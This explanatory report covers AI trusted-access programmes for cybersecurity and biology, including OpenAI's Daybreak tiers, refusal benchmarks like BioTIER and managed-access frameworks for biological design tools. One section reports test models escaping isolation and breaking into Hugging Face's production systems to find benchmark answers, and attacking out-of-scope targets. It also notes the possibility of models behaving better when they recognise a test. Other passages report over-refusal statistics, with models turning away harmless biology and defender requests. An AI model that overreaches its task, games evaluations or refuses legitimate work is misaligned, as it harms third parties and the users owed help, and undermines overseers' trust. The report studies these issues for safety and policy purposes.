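Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported that by August many defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading AI models. On 10 August OpenAI reorganised its access levels into two tiers under the name Daybreak and released GPT-5.6-Cyber.

Daybreak Blue customers use the general-purpose model (GPT-5.6 Sol at the time) without the system-level classifiers that screen cybersecurity requests from the public. OpenAI recommends this tier to most defenders, for work such as code review, malware analysis and incident response. Daybreak Red customers can also use models that OpenAI has trained separately for security work. Red is for people who develop exploits or simulate attacks on systems with the owner's permission.

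OpenAI compared the models by measuring how often each completed advanced cybersecurity requests, including bypassing a login, gaining higher privileges on a machine, and building an exploit chain, which combines several flaws into one attack. OpenAI published the results in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

| Model and access | What OpenAI changed | Advanced requests completed |
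|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | Nothing | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Removed the classifiers | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | Trained the model to refuse less | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | Trained a newer model to refuse less and to do some specialised tasks better | 95.0% |

Blue removes the classifiers but keeps Sol's trained refusals, which stop nearly all of these requests on their own, so the figure barely changes. If Sol behaved the same way in both conditions, the classifiers blocked about a quarter of the few requests it would have answered (0.5 of 2.0 percentage points). The announcement doesn't give the number of test requests, so this quarter could be a handful of prompts.

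Blue may still be very useful. The test used requests at the edge of what OpenAI allows anyone to do, and most defenders usually do less sensitive work, where a classifier is more likely to be the only obstacle. But OpenAI's August figures don't include a completion rate for that work, so they don't show how much Blue customers gain.

Red's higher figures come from training. Because GPT-5.6-Cyber's weights themselves make it more likely to help, OpenAI has to run it as a separate model and control who can reach it. Anthropic relaxes the classifiers around a single set of weights, so its method can only allow requests that the model itself wouldn't refuse. OpenAI's method overcomes the model's own refusals, but it creates a more dangerous set of weights to guard.

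One of OpenAI's published examples shows how much it relaxed its restrictions. GPT-5.6-Cyber wrote a tool that gets around an operating system's protection of stored browser data, while GPT-5.5-Cyber refused when asked for the same tool. The request comes close to credential theft, which OpenAI said in May its safeguards still blocked for verified users. But penetration testers need such tools, and security researchers had complained to OpenAI about the older model's persistent refusals.

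The completion rates mostly measure willingness, since a model that can write an excellent exploit but declines to do so scores zero on that request. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of the requests and Sol under Blue 2.0%, but that gap doesn't show how much better GPT-5.6-Cyber is at hacking. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber outperformed OpenAI's other models at every task, but OpenAI's own results were mixed. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better at turning known flaws into exploits in one benchmark, ExploitGym. In a harder one, ExploitBench, Sol did best under the standard limit of 300 steps. Sol also scored higher at finding and reporting vulnerabilities, which OpenAI attributed to the Cyber model's shorter reports. OpenAI rated both models High rather than Critical.

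### Admission and conditions

OpenAI says it controls access to both tiers through identity verification, account security, monitoring, limits on approved uses, and legal attestations in which the customer promises to do only authorised work. It does not approve anyone under 18, and the programme is unavailable in some regions.

An individual also needs a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that they connect when they sign in. This means a stolen password isn't enough to get into the account. OpenAI first set a deadline of 1 September for keys, and its help pages later gave existing members until 1 October. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager does not count, because the secret used to sign in must be impossible to copy off the device. Organisations go through a separate process, and in May OpenAI let them attest that their own sign-in system resisted phishing.

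According to OpenAI, an approved company using the API has to enable Daybreak for a particular project and specify it in each API request. Otherwise the standard safeguards apply. A bank can therefore give its security team a permissive model while keeping the standard safeguards on its website's chatbot.

The June terms limited access to a customer's internal security work and banned resale. In August, OpenAI loosened these terms for approved partners such as Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike, which may use the models in products and services for their own customers. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) specifies that access to the model stays with the partner. The arrangement could help a hospital or small manufacturer that would never apply for access on its own. But OpenAI then depends on the partner to establish that the customer owns the system being tested.

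Anthropic stores Mythos conversations for 30 days by default. OpenAI has been less strict about zero data retention, under which a provider keeps no record of a customer's conversations. In April OpenAI warned that customers using permissive models might face limits on zero retention, particularly if they came through another company's platform, where OpenAI might know less about who they were and what they were doing. In June it said Trusted Access did not include zero retention by default. By mid-November it treated Trusted Access and zero retention as separate settings, so a customer that already had zero retention could keep it.

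The newest model, GPT-6 Cyber, has a stricter rule. A project with zero retention must set up a safeguard that OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing before using the model. Every customer's network address must also be on an approved list.

Some of the vetting is hard for outsiders to assess. OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a refusal or give details of the checks behind it. OpenAI also found a technical problem in its verification process, removed access from the affected Blue accounts, apologised, and asked their owners to apply again. It did not say whether the problem had given access to anyone who should have been rejected.

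### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber

On 1 September OpenAI announced that its next general-purpose model, GPT-6 Astra, was the first it had rated Critical in cybersecurity, because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems on its own.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but it might have seen some of those flaws in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better than Sol on this test too, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it built an attack that ran commands on the host computer after a browser opened a file.

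OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the protections, then divided access by domain. The public would get Astra for general use, with strict cyber safeguards, and only a small group of alpha testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* that the group included the US government and organisations responsible for critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name them. OpenAI was now choosing a few recipients itself, much as Anthropic had done with Glasswing, but only for advanced cybersecurity work, so a company that wanted Astra for financial analysis did not have to wait for the security programme.

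The public version of Astra relies more on trained refusal than Sol did. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests and Sol refused 59%. The 8.5% that Astra didn't refuse would be a substantial gap without other safeguards, so OpenAI also runs classifiers and watches for patterns across conversations. OpenAI still judges whole accounts to some extent, and Astra refuses a wider range of requests from those it considers higher risk. Suspected users now get this more cautious Astra instead of an older model.

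OpenAI intended to extend Astra's advanced cyber use to Daybreak Blue after the alpha test, but had not done so by mid-November. Blue customers could still use Astra only with standard safeguards, and needed Red approval to get fewer refusals. Blue did reduce refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

| Model, mid-November 2026 | With Blue approval | With Red approval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
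| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Not available | Available |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Not available | Only with separate approval |

A customer's tier alone no longer determines what they can do, because OpenAI also decides model by model. OpenAI now warns approved customers on its help pages that system-level safeguards may still block, slow or reroute some requests, which qualifies its August statement that Blue "removes" the classifiers.

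OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work, on 5 November. It rated the model Critical as well and gave it first to selected Red customers, with the rest of the tier to follow. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, against 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). The Insider's Russian-language report, *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*, puts Astra's score at 42.4%. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox, and the browser's maker, Mozilla, has released fixes for many of them. The researchers also developed working exploits for 948 flaws in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system.

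Those discoveries show that the model is useful for defence, but they are weaker evidence for the access programme, because OpenAI's own staff made them and could have done so without admitting any customers. The case for wider access rests more on reports from members. The technology chief of SpecterOps, a security firm with early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, said that the model took less than a day to do a job that earlier models had failed to do, on and off, for weeks. The report comes from one satisfied partner and appears in OpenAI's announcement, but it is plausible because SpecterOps has knowledge of its clients' systems that OpenAI lacks.

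### When a trusted user has an untrustworthy model

All the admission rules concern the person or company using the model. In July the user was OpenAI itself, which was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym with their cyber refusals reduced. Shivam reports in *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge* that the models found vulnerabilities, gained internet access and got into the production systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting platform, to look for the benchmark's solutions. OpenAI did not find out until a week later.

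No identity check would have prevented this, because nobody at OpenAI wanted the attack. A security firm that gives a permissive model an authorised task runs the same kind of risk. Even if the firm signed every attestation honestly, the model may attack a neighbouring system because that looks like the quickest way to finish the task. OpenAI acknowledged in August that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk "whether from misuse or misalignment". Misalignment here means that the model pursues something its user did not intend.

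OpenAI reported that the production safeguards it had in July would probably have stopped the Hugging Face attack. That should reassure ordinary users more than Daybreak customers, who have asked OpenAI to reduce some of its safeguards. With fewer filters, these customers depend heavily on the model staying within its task.

OpenAI has tried to train the models to do so. For Astra, it built a test based on the July incident, which gave models the hardest tasks in ExploitGym and placed tempting targets in the security infrastructure around them. Without production safeguards, Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests in which it was told to develop exploits, while Astra never tried. In a separate test, Astra never tried to get around an automatic reviewer that had just rejected one of its actions.

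The Next Web reported in September that Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol in simulations run by the UK's AI Security Institute. With the cyber classifiers switched off, a pre-release version of Astra attacked out-of-scope targets unprompted in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. OpenAI's test ranked the two models in the opposite order. The two tests used different situations, and perhaps different versions of Astra, so both results can be correct. But OpenAI designed its test around a failure it already knew about, and a model can learn to avoid one kind of failure without learning to respect boundaries in general. The institute's result suggests that this was at least partly true of the version it tested.

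The same doubt applies to GPT-6 Cyber. It avoided an out-of-scope service in 99.93% of OpenAI's tests, and in all of them when it had safety instructions. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, did not avoid it in about 5%, according to The Insider. But The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays a CyberScoop report that GPT-6 Cyber's training included a simulation of the Hugging Face incident, so it would be expected to score well on a similar test. OpenAI is also concerned that a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Even if the 99.93% rate held in real use, 10,000 tasks with a similar opportunity and no safety instructions would produce about seven attacks on the wrong system.

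In addition to training, OpenAI runs classifiers on Astra and similar models that examine the model's written reasoning and actions and automatically stop anything that looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the system may then ask the user to review the action before the task continues, while over the API the task ends. This monitoring addresses the gap in user vetting because it works even when the user is honest and has noticed nothing wrong. It also stops some legitimate work, particularly long tasks that an agent carries out by itself.

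OpenAI leaves much of the last layer, the precautions taken during use, to the customer. In August it strongly encouraged but did not require Daybreak customers to let an automatic reviewer check risky actions in Codex. It also advised them to run security work in isolated environments, without access to sensitive production systems or the open internet. OpenAI had tried to isolate its own tests in July, but the models got out. After further incidents, it paused training of its most capable models in late September. When it resumed in October, it cut them off from the internet, which customers who use a model to test live systems can't always do.

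Tight restrictions can also hinder defenders in such an emergency. Forlini reports that Hugging Face's staff turned to Anthropic's models for help against the July attack, but the models refused, so the company used an open-weight Chinese model instead. Alex Goller of the security firm Illumio told Infosecurity Magazine that Daybreak Blue closes this gap. It mainly helps organisations that have already joined, since a company under attack can't wait for OpenAI to review its application. Some security researchers complain that even Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can remove the guardrails from an open-weight model without any vetting.

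## Biology and chemistry in general-purpose models

OpenAI lets individual security researchers apply for less restricted cybersecurity models, but in biology it accepts only organisations and holds them responsible for what their staff do. Anthropic has given a small number of vetted life-science users access to its most capable models, while its public Fable models still route professional biology questions to a weaker model. Both companies assess chemistry together with biology, although there are legal and practical obstacles to chemical weapons that don't apply to biological ones.

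### OpenAI's two routes for biologists

ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High capability in biology, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says that OpenAI's safeguards "can create high friction" for legitimate researchers, and offers selected institutions more detailed answers on dual-use subjects. Under the program, the models still block anything associated with weaponisation, and OpenAI still monitors for abuse.

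Organisations can now apply through OpenAI's form *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. It covers OpenAI's mainline models, the general-purpose ones the company sells to everyone. Applicants must prove their identity and affiliation, and their research purpose must fit their institution's mission. Approved uses include vaccine development, genomics, biosafety, regulatory work and supervised teaching.

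Much of the form concerns the applicant organisation's employees. The organisation attests that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls against insiders, and a named person who oversees use of the programme. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects unauthorised access or misuse. OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion, without a refund.

Insiders are a serious concern in biology. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001. He died before any trial, but if the FBI was right, the attacker would have passed a check on his employer and training. OpenAI cannot see inside a laboratory, so it depends on the institution to notice such a person. The attestations give the institution a reason to look for one, but OpenAI can't tell from them how well it looks.

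OpenAI directs organisations that need its most capable biology models to GPT-Rosalind, a separate family of models for the life sciences. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes an April launch limited to qualified enterprise customers in the United States. Moderna, Amgen and the Allen Institute were among the first organisations to work with GPT-Rosalind. Its first version beat the mainline GPT-5.4 on six of the 11 practical research tasks in LABBench2.

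OpenAI later gave selected US government and allied bodies working on public health and biodefence access to GPT-Rosalind. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is studying how the model could help design medical countermeasures, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) works on developing vaccines faster. OpenAI also sponsors access for companies that build defensive tools, such as Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which screens orders for synthetic DNA. The research preview opened to eligible organisations worldwide in June (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*) and became a regular product in September.

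OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two access tiers. Discovery covers everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments. Research is for frontier biology and includes the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which only a limited set of approved organisations can use. OpenAI monitors Discovery more strictly than Research even though Discovery has the less capable model, presumably because Research customers have passed an additional review.

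A laboratory at a US university can apply through its lead scientist under a separate academic plan. A university email address is not enough, and approval for one laboratory does not cover others. Nobody may build GPT-Rosalind into a product for outside users. In cybersecurity, by contrast, OpenAI lets approved partners use its permissive models to serve their own customers.

### Anthropic's invitation

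Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which the company set up with the US government, is smaller. When Anthropic announced the first participants in September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, with partners in other countries to follow. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a guide by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, quotes Anthropic's description of the programme as an "invite-only beta". Anthropic has since broadened the programme to include Opus and Sonnet models. Interested organisations can leave their details on Anthropic's sign-up page, *Claude Mythos access*, and wait to hear whether they may be eligible.

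In June, Anthropic planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards for members, but it now gives them safeguards designed for professional research, which are looser than the public ones.

| Programme | Who may apply | What approval unlocks | Monitoring and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations whose mission includes biology research | Mainline models for approved biology work | Insider controls, a named overseer, 24-hour notice of misuse |
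| GPT-Rosalind Discovery | Organisations with a business agreement | A Rosalind 5.5 model for everyday research | Closer monitoring than Research |
| GPT-Rosalind Research | The same, after an additional review | More capable models for frontier biology | Approved staff and internal work only |
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Invited organisations, at first in the US | Claude models with looser biology safeguards | Other safeguards stay on; Mythos conversations kept for 30 days by default |

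OpenAI publishes its criteria and admitted organisations abroad sooner than Anthropic did, so its programme is easier to plan around, especially for companies outside the United States. Anthropic's slower approach gives it fewer customers to monitor but leaves most biologists with the weaker models. When Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, it warned that researchers in biology and chemistry would still be limited to Opus-class models, even though biologists had received most of its research support until then.

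### Where BioTIER draws the line

A developer can't separate beneficial biology from harmful biology by topic alone. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. Another is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed after isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A person with bad intentions can describe dangerous work in the same terms.

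Anthropic's classifier learns what to block and what to allow from a written set of rules called a constitution. For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the rules to exempt harmless uses in detail, and asked internal and outside experts for comments before retraining the classifier. The updated classifier still blocks professional research.

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, propose a narrower line. They work at SecureBio, an American biosecurity organisation, and their benchmark consists of 542 prompts. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote the prompts by hand, and each prompt had to win consensus approval in three rounds of review. The benchmark sorts them into three sets:

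- Catastrophe Avoidance has 249 prompts on the most dangerous subjects, such as obtaining high-risk pathogens or evading checks on DNA orders. Models should refuse these to everyone, except people who test the safeguards.
- Biomedical DURC (dual-use research of concern) has 149 prompts, for instance on general methods for engineering viruses. Models should refuse these to the public but answer verified researchers whose institutions supervise them.
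- Related Biology has 144 prompts that models should answer for anyone. They include ordinary laboratory technique and widely known facts about pathogens and bioweapons.

The last set makes the test harder to pass with a crude filter. Ten of its 24 themes are close to the boundary, so a model that refuses every prompt containing the word "bioweapon" will lose marks. Some of the dangerous prompts don't name any organism, so a keyword filter would miss them.

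### Refusing too little and refusing too much

Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models from ten developers between April and July 2026. They gave each model each prompt ten times, and three smaller models voted on whether each response contained what the user had asked for. Useful responses counted as answers even if they included a warning, while vague or generic ones counted as refusals.

| Model | Dangerous and dual-use prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
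|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% in May, 95.0% in July | about 86–89% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% in May, 68.0% in July | about 95–98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% in May, 52.3% in July | about 98–100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% in May, 73.5% in July | about 98–100% |
| gpt-oss-120b (open-weight) | 47.1% | about 98–100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (open-weight) | 5.6% | about 98–100% |

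The Claude models refused more dangerous requests than the other models did, but also more harmless ones. Sonnet 4.6 refused roughly 34 of the 144 prompts it should have answered. Most of these mistakes involved prompts near the boundary between harmless and dangerous, so a student asking about cell division would seldom have noticed, but someone teaching a biosecurity course probably would have. Opus 4.8's scores also matter for Fable 5, which originally sent it the biology requests that a classifier had flagged. Opus 4.8 would usually have refused the dangerous ones.

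The first column combines the catastrophic prompts with the dual-use ones, so models with the same score can behave very differently. A model that refused all 249 catastrophic prompts and answered all 149 dual-use ones would score 62.6%. Its developer might have chosen that policy because it trusted the public with ordinary dual-use research. Another model could get the same score by answering many catastrophic prompts and refusing an equal number of dual-use ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives Beam, a newer model, 64.6%, the second-highest score of the 13 models compared, but that figure alone doesn't show which requests Beam answered.

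Gemini's change between May and July is the best evidence that stricter safeguards need not make a model less useful. Its refusal rate on dangerous and dual-use prompts rose by 28 percentage points, while its score on harmless prompts changed by no more than about two points. Nearly all the July refusals came from an API filter that had produced none in May. Over the same period, the refusal rates of GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 fell by 15 and 12 points. Customers and regulators who rely on old test results may therefore be wrong about the current service.

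Marshall and colleagues also found a gap common to nearly all the models. A single theme, which they don't name for safety reasons, accounted for 42–45% of the prompts that the four strictest models wrongly answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on that theme. If developers train their models on similar ideas of what is dangerous, they can all miss the same danger.

The benchmark measures willingness to answer, so it counts a wrong answer the same as a useful one. It doesn't include jailbreaks, long conversations or languages other than English, any of which might lower the refusal rates. The researchers tested models as the general public gets them, so the results don't show whether a trusted-access programme lets members get answers to the 149 dual-use prompts while still refusing the other 249, which is the main purpose of such a programme.

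### How much a model helps a novice in the laboratory

These restrictions are worth their drawbacks only if the models would otherwise help someone cause harm. The most direct evidence comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted procedures relevant to virology, some with help from mid-2025 language models and some without.

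Of the participants with a model, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without one. If the groups were about equal in size, that is four people with a model and five without. The researchers found no statistically significant benefit overall, but Marshall and colleagues point out that the trial had limited power to detect one because so many participants in both groups failed. Even if ten people with a model had finished and only five without, the difference would not have met the usual standard for significance.

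The results for individual tasks were more favourable to the models. A later estimate that pooled these tasks found that the assisted group's success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times the other group's, though the uncertainty range included the possibility of no benefit. A gain of that size would matter in a long procedure because it would compound across steps. If it applied to each of three consecutive steps, completing all three would be about 2.7 times as likely. The trial's completion rates show no sign of such an effect, but only about nine participants finished, so the rates were very unlikely to reveal one.

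The trial is good evidence that a mid-2025 model did not turn most novices into competent virologists. This counts against treating a high score on a biology quiz as proof of practical danger. The trial is much weaker evidence about 2026 models. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that biological capability scores have kept rising across model generations, including on tests of laboratory troubleshooting. These are also benchmark scores, so only another laboratory trial could show how much of the improvement carries over to laboratory work.

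The trial also provides little evidence about how much models help experts. Its results with novices are relevant to OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, which both concern people with basic training. But when Anthropic widened its biology safeguards for Fable 5, it was worried about well-resourced groups doing risky research, whose members may already have laboratory skills. A model could save such a group months of work even if it gave beginners little help.

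### The viral-shell test

Anthropic supported its decision with a test on adeno-associated viruses, which carry the genetic material in many gene therapies. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, supplied unpublished candidates. Models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Anthropic had not explicitly trained its Mythos-class models for this task, and they used only their biological reasoning, but they did better than sophisticated protein language models from other developers.

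The results were unpublished, so the models can't have reproduced them from their training data. The test therefore shows that a general-purpose model can perform a useful specialist task in virology that nobody deliberately trained it to do. A classifier that blocks only questions about weapons would not stop a skilled person from using this ability, since a gene-therapy laboratory could make the same request. This is a reasonable argument for broad safeguards.

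The test covers only a small part of what making a dangerous virus would require. Anthropic describes shell assembly as the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting. How easily a virus spreads between people depends on much more, including the host's immune system and behaviour. Predicting a property is also easier than designing a virus that has it. The test involved no human user, so it doesn't measure how much the model would help an attacker.

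OpenAI ran a different test with Dyno, using unpublished RNA sequences, and presented the result as a reason to buy GPT-Rosalind. It compared the model with 57 past scores from human experts. The model's best of ten attempts ranked above the 95th percentile at predicting what a sequence would do and around the 84th at generating new sequences. Using the best of ten attempts favors the model if the experts had fewer tries. The two companies drew different conclusions from similar abilities, and both can be right, because gene-therapy researchers would benefit most from the capability and are also most restricted by a broad safeguard.

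### Chemistry

Developers have practical reasons to group chemistry with biology. Toxins are chemicals that living things make, and both the chemical and the biological weapons treaties cover them. Drug companies need both subjects at once. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* describes an update that Tarre says improved the model's medicinal chemistry and laboratory troubleshooting. A single classifier is also simpler to build than two that give conflicting results on toxicology.

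Because biology and chemistry are grouped together, chemists face restrictions whose published justification is mostly biological. Anthropic gave two reasons for widening the safeguards, risky biological research and the models' growing skill at real scientific tasks, and its example was a virus. Its tabletop exercise for Mythos 5.1, part of the joint assessment of chemical and biological risk, paired AI experts with biologists. Anthropic does cite a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain chemical as well as biological weapons programmes. But such states already employ chemists, and it's less clear how much a chatbot's refusal hinders them.

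There is also less evidence on how well the safeguards work for chemistry. BioTIER covers toxins but no other chemistry, though SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* lists chemical topics among its plans. The access programmes don't fit chemists well either. A medicinal chemist at a drug company can qualify as a life scientist, but someone who develops pesticides or industrial solvents might trigger the same classifier and have no obvious programme to join.

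Chemistry has stronger controls than biology outside the model. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lists toxic chemicals and their precursors. Member states declare certain production and trade, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit plants. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectorate. Someone who wants a large amount of a chemical agent also has to buy or make large amounts of its ingredients, which gives suppliers and customs officers a chance to notice, whereas a pathogen can be grown from a small sample. If a model's safeguard fails, a chemical plot still faces more checks than a biological one, which supports a narrower restriction on chemistry than on biology.

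These controls work best against known substances. The convention covers any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, but a supplier checking an order mostly relies on a list. A model that could design new agents, or new ways to make known ones, would weaken that check.

In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina and colleagues describe an experiment with their company's software for proposing new drug molecules. The software normally steered away from toxic molecules, but for a conference on weapons control, they made it look for toxicity instead. In under six hours, it proposed about 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including known chemical warfare agents and new molecules that it predicted would be more toxic.

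The researchers did not make any of the molecules. The predictions could be wrong, and many of the molecules might be unstable or impossible to produce without controlled ingredients. The study shows that searching for toxic candidates can be fast and inexpensive, but this search is only an early part of making a weapon.

The paper discussed controlled access as one response. A developer could offer such a model through an API and release the code and data only on request, which would let the developer see who was using the model and cut off their access. The paper concerned specialised drug-discovery software that ran without a general-purpose chatbot, so the safeguards on Claude or GPT would not have affected the experiment.

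## Biological design tools: matching access to the risk of the tool

The drug-discovery software in Urbina's experiment is one of many specialised AI tools for scientists. Biological AI tools are models trained on biological data, such as protein sequences or genomes. Some predict the shape of a protein, and others, called biological design tools, propose new proteins, genes or whole viruses. Many biological AI tools add little to the risk of a biological attack. In January 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American security organisation, proposed that developers leave those tools open and restrict the rest in proportion to their risk.

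### How these tools differ from chatbots

People make requests to a chatbot in ordinary language, which often reveals what they want. Someone using a protein design tool may enter only a string of letters that represents a protein, and a vaccine developer and an attacker could enter the same string. The tool returns more strings, which are also hard to check. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) explain in *Know your scientist* that screening software can recognise a sequence similar to a known pathogen's but misses new designs, and that nobody can yet reliably predict whether a sequence would be harmful.

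Governments also have less control over who builds these tools. Training a leading chatbot takes so much computing power that governments can restrict exports of the chips or require reports from companies that train very large models. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, points out that many biological tools need only modest computing power and public data. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* adds that computing power may be a poor guide to a tool's risk, so a reporting rule based on it could miss the dangerous ones.

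Most of the latest models come from academic laboratories, according to *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary by an academic at the University of Virginia. Academics customarily publish their code and weights so that others can check the work and build on it.

Chatbots and biological design tools also help different people. At an expert workshop described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), several participants worried that chatbots would bring biological knowledge to many more people, while others worried that design tools would let people who are already skilled do more harm. Using an advanced design tool well usually takes training in both biology and computing.

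### How many tools cause concern

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, and RAND Europe, part of the American research organisation RAND, tried to find out how many of these tools are dangerous. They identified 1,131 tools from 76 countries and chose 57 of the most advanced to assess in detail. They considered what someone could misuse each tool for, how mature it was and how easily people could get it.

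RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rates 13 of the 57 tools red (high concern) and 15 amber (needing case-by-case follow-up). The other 29 needed no immediate action. Several red tools perform tasks such as predicting mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. According to Zakaria, over 60% of the red tools are open source, or at least eight of the 13. No access scheme can now restrict the published versions of those tools.

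Red tools make up 23% of the 57 tools assessed, but the assessors picked those 57 because they were advanced, so the share among all 1,131 is probably much lower. A red rating also doesn't show how much a tool would help a real attacker. In *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools*, Carter, Wheeler and colleagues (2024) found it unclear who could use such tools effectively and how easily anyone could turn a design into a physical organism.

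### Four risk levels and two forms of access

Carter and colleagues called for a written framework for managed access, in which a developer gives a tool only to people it has checked. Fourteen months later, Carter and Butchello (2026) wrote one for NTI, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, drawing on six case studies, interviews with 15 people and a workshop. The framework is voluntary, and they expect developers to adapt it.

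The framework covers access through an API and access to the whole model, meaning its code, training data and weights. A developer can also publish the code alone, which may be enough for other scientists to judge the method. But anyone with the code, the training data and enough computing power can build an equivalent model. A developer who wants to keep control of the model therefore has to withhold the weights and, unless training is very expensive, the data too.

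The framework sets the conditions for each form of access at four risk levels.

| Risk level | Example | Who may have the whole model | Who may use the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A tool that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A broad protein or genome model that nobody has validated in experiments | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
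| 3, medium | A tool that designs variants of one gene-therapy virus | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to access the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | A tool trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experimental data | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to access the tool |

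Above level 1, users must meet the same condition to use a tool through an API as to download a tool one level lower. The condition for API access is less strict because the host can notice unusual numbers or patterns of queries, refuse designs related to high-risk pathogens, and question the user. But Carter and Butchello concede that many of these methods are underdeveloped, so a developer who relaxes the entry checks now would be relying on monitoring that may not work well yet.

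The checks on users are cumulative, so each row of the next table includes everything in the rows above it.

| The user must | What the host checks |
|---|---|
| Be identifiable and legitimate | An email address or phone number, and affiliation with an institution or group that has a legitimate interest in such tools |
| Also have a reason to access the tool | Identity, by a call or a government document; links to the scientific community, such as publications or an employer with a relevant mission; training on misuse, where a course exists |
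| Also have a specific project | Project plans, using grant documents, evidence of institutional support or oversight, or a colleague who knows about the work |

Even the requirements in the strictest row are lighter than those many DNA manufacturers set for orders of sequences resembling a pathogen's. These manufacturers often require signed approval from the biosafety officer at the customer's institution. The difference is reasonable because they ship physical material, while the tool produces only a design.

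At level 2, licences let users share a downloaded model only with other identifiable, legitimate users, and at levels 3 and 4 they don't allow sharing at all. Because gated downloads can still leak, Carter and Butchello suggest keeping the riskier tools in a protected computing environment, where approved users can work with the weights but can't export them.

The developer decides which level its tool belongs to, starting with what the tool could contribute to an attack, based on a list of misuse scenarios adapted from the CLTR and RAND index. The developer then considers three things that may raise the level: new experimental data in training or validation, the ability to produce designs unlike anything in nature, and good performance across a wide range of organisms. Experimental data matters because it is scarce, especially for pathogens, so a tool trained or validated on new data may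 do things that other tools can't.

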